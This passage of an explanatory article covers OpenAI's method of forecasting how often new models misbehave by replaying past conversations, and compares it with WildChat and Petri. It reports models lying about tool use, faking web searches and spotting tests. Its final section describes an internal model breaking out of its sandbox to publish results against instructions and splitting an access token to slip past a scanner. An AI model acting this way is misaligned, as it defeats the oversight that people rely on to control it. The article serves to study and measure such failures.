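| The 13 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 | 7 |
| The 14 smaller changes | 8 | 9 |

Replay correctly predicted 12 of the 13 large changes and the difficult prompts predicted 7, but much of replay's lead comes from three changes in extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to any difficult prompt on extremism, so the set predicted no change, and these ties counted as misses. Replay got all three right, but on very little evidence. In the first, the simulated rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, replay correctly predicted 9 of 10 large changes and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

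Before release, a developer can see how large a change each method predicts, but not which rates will actually change a lot. In the published figures, when replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 10 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 17 for the difficult prompts. Replay was still more accurate, and it needs no separate set of prompts for each behaviour, but its advantage is much smaller here than in the headline result.

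### Predicting the rate

Replay also gives a forecast of the rate itself. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
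| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall far below GPT-5.2's, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

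OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they seem, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, repeating GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5, and a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation.

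The researchers had planned a formal test against this assumption of unchanged rates. If *q* is the real rate of a behaviour and *p* the forecast, the forecast's loss is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest on average when *p* equals the true rate. Replay had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the claim that replay is more accurate.

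A few common behaviours largely decided this result. Replay's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts. Its loss on calculator hacking left it behind overall, because its gains and losses on the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out. The result was so sensitive that correcting one typing error moved the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was.

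Replay had a smaller error than the assumption of unchanged rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Grouping behaviours by how much their rates changed also groups them by how wrong the assumption of unchanged rates was, so the overall result is the fairer comparison. OpenAI's summary compares replay with unchanged rates only for the large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports replay's success in predicting the direction of change (as 92% against 54%) but not its failure to beat the assumption of unchanged rates.

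Replay estimated the real rate better than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (*p* = 0.047). The researchers converted scores on the difficult prompts into rates by fitting a line for each kind of content to results from just three earlier models. They found and corrected an error in this procedure after seeing the real rates, so they do not count the result as confirmation.

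The team had also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore still blind, but they were not made in advance. The original forecasts of 6 March, registered before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative (*p* = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts). A developer who has measured the current model's harm rate should therefore use that rate as the baseline for judging other forecasts.

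### Where the largest errors came from

A replay can go wrong because users start bringing different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Let *F* be the original forecast, from GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and *R* the real rate. Then

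*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*).

*F*/*S* shows the effect of changing the conversations, because the model and the simulation stay the same. *S*/*R* shows the effect of the simulation, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least 8.

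Replaying more conversations would only have given a more precise estimate near 1.7, when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers suspect the gap arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. The model's tools are a more lasting problem, because the results of web searches and commands depend on outside systems that keep changing.

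The shop could check for this kind of error before a launch by replaying the *old* assistant on its own past conversations. The simulated harm rate should match the one already measured. Since neither the model nor the customers have changed, any clear gap suggests an error in the simulation. OpenAI's figures show such a gap for GPT-5.2, whose simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 turned out too low by a similar proportion.

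Correcting the new forecast by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But making the same kind of correction for all nine kinds of disallowed content in the direction test would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one about the same. The check is more useful for finding where the simulation needs work than for deciding how much to correct a forecast.

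Changes in the conversations mattered less but were not negligible. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts used conversations from a longer period.

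### Simulating the tools

To make tools more realistic, the researchers worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so they had a second language model make up the result of each tool call.

This worked poorly until they gave the second model more to go on:

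- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge then compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% of the time with all four additions, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

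The experiment used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own employees. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is better evidence that the simulation is realistic than its ability to fool a judge. The simulation also predicted that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories. The paper does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so it does not yet show that the simulation can predict rates that aren't already known.

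### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed conversations should contain fewer of the signs that let a model recognise a test. The June version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives three measures for GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. For the other two, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for remarks about an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight.

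| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

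On all three measures, replay is far closer to real use than to the tests for scheming and reward hacking. The model seemed to recognise the ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model may still be able to tell replay from real use even if it labels both as tests at similar rates. It could label 5% of each set as tests and still find some other difference between them when prompted to sort one from the other. The Codex experiment included this harder task, though with only one model as the judge.

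The figures also may not hold for newer models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news outlet Transformer reported that the model's outputs included references to being evaluated much more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while showing less of its reasoning overall.

### New behaviours and rare ones

The 20 forecasts cover only behaviours that someone had thought to track, so the researchers also ran an automated audit to look for others. They report that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release, and that calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT over the period. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

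For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of real replies. They chose the threshold as follows:

1. Assume that the audit notices any new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the 700,000 conversations.
2. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times, and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.
3. Even if there are 10 such behaviours, the chance that any of them occurs too seldom for the audit to notice is at most 5%.

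The audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted. The calculation is sound, but its first step assumes that the audit would detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred. The main evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, and a subtler form of deception might occur a hundred times without the audit detecting it.

OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so replays are unlikely to reveal much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then adjusting the estimates for that selection. This would not help if the failure depends on an ability the old model lacked, because the old conversations may never require it.

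### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's traffic, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested a substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours with their rates in real use.

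For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). The real rates range over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts do separate common problems from rare ones. They are less useful for checking a specific target, because a forecast that exactly met the shop's target of 1 in 1,000 would be compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 90. In the main study, which covered fewer models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

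WildChat also preserved some of the differences between models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each behaviour, once by WildChat and once by real use, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the original WildChat conversations come from models that never did this.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of only 3.6 that they give for eight misalignment categories, which include these six. An error factor can't be smaller than 1, so if 37 were a ratio of ordinary averages, the average for the eight categories would be at least 28. A few very large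 misses, or different ways of averaging, could explain the discrepancy. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for the small number of cases, so the weakness is probably real even if its size is unclear.

The weakness is unsurprising because WildChat contains little work with tools. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

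Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because the judge could no longer see the doubts that the model had left out of its answer.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll then collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining oversight. The two rankings of these eleven models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

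This agreement is surprising because one method uses everyday chat and the other uses elaborate traps. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case easy-to-run tests on everyday prompts would be informative about serious risks. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, and the agreement would then be weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

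One way to decide would be to split Petri's score into severe misconduct and ordinary faults, then see which part agrees with the WildChat ranking. Comparing models of the same age would also help, because if newer models do better on both measures for unrelated reasons, the rankings will agree even if the measures have little else in common.

The judge might also favour models from its own company. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. Sheahan and Carroll had no private data from the other companies, so they could not check either ranking against how those companies' models behave in use.

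### Errors that a correct forecast can hide

In OpenAI's study, the same judge scored the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but a fault in the judge affects both rates. If the shop's judge misses half of all harmful replies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the assistant gives twice as many harmful replies as the shop believes. The shop would still need planted transcripts or human readers to discover this.

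The choice of conversations also limits the results. OpenAI supplied the models, the judge and the data, and studied only part of one product's traffic. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and everything that reached the models through other companies' software. The study doesn't cover an assistant like the shop's, both because it runs on a rented model and because it accepts uploaded receipts.

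Each forecast also rests on a single reply from the new model. The earlier turns come from the old model, so the new one may start from a situation it would not have created. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in the researchers' preliminary experiments. That may be true of ordinary chat, but it is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for hours.

### Failures in long-running work

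A month after publishing the forecasts, OpenAI reported that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed failures in an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The failures appeared during limited use inside the company, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to cut it off from the outside, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, then got through and made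 the submission.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that held them. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

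OpenAI does not say whether it had run a deployment simulation on this model, so the incidents do not show that the method failed. But replaying single replies would probably have missed them. Records of earlier models would contain many tasks in which the sandbox blocked the model and it stopped, but none in which a model kept trying for an hour. This model's next reply after such a block might have been a harmless second attempt. A judge has to read the whole sequence, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is not.

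OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it could run.

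The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not publish how many tasks the model completed in that time, so outsiders cannot use this report to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.
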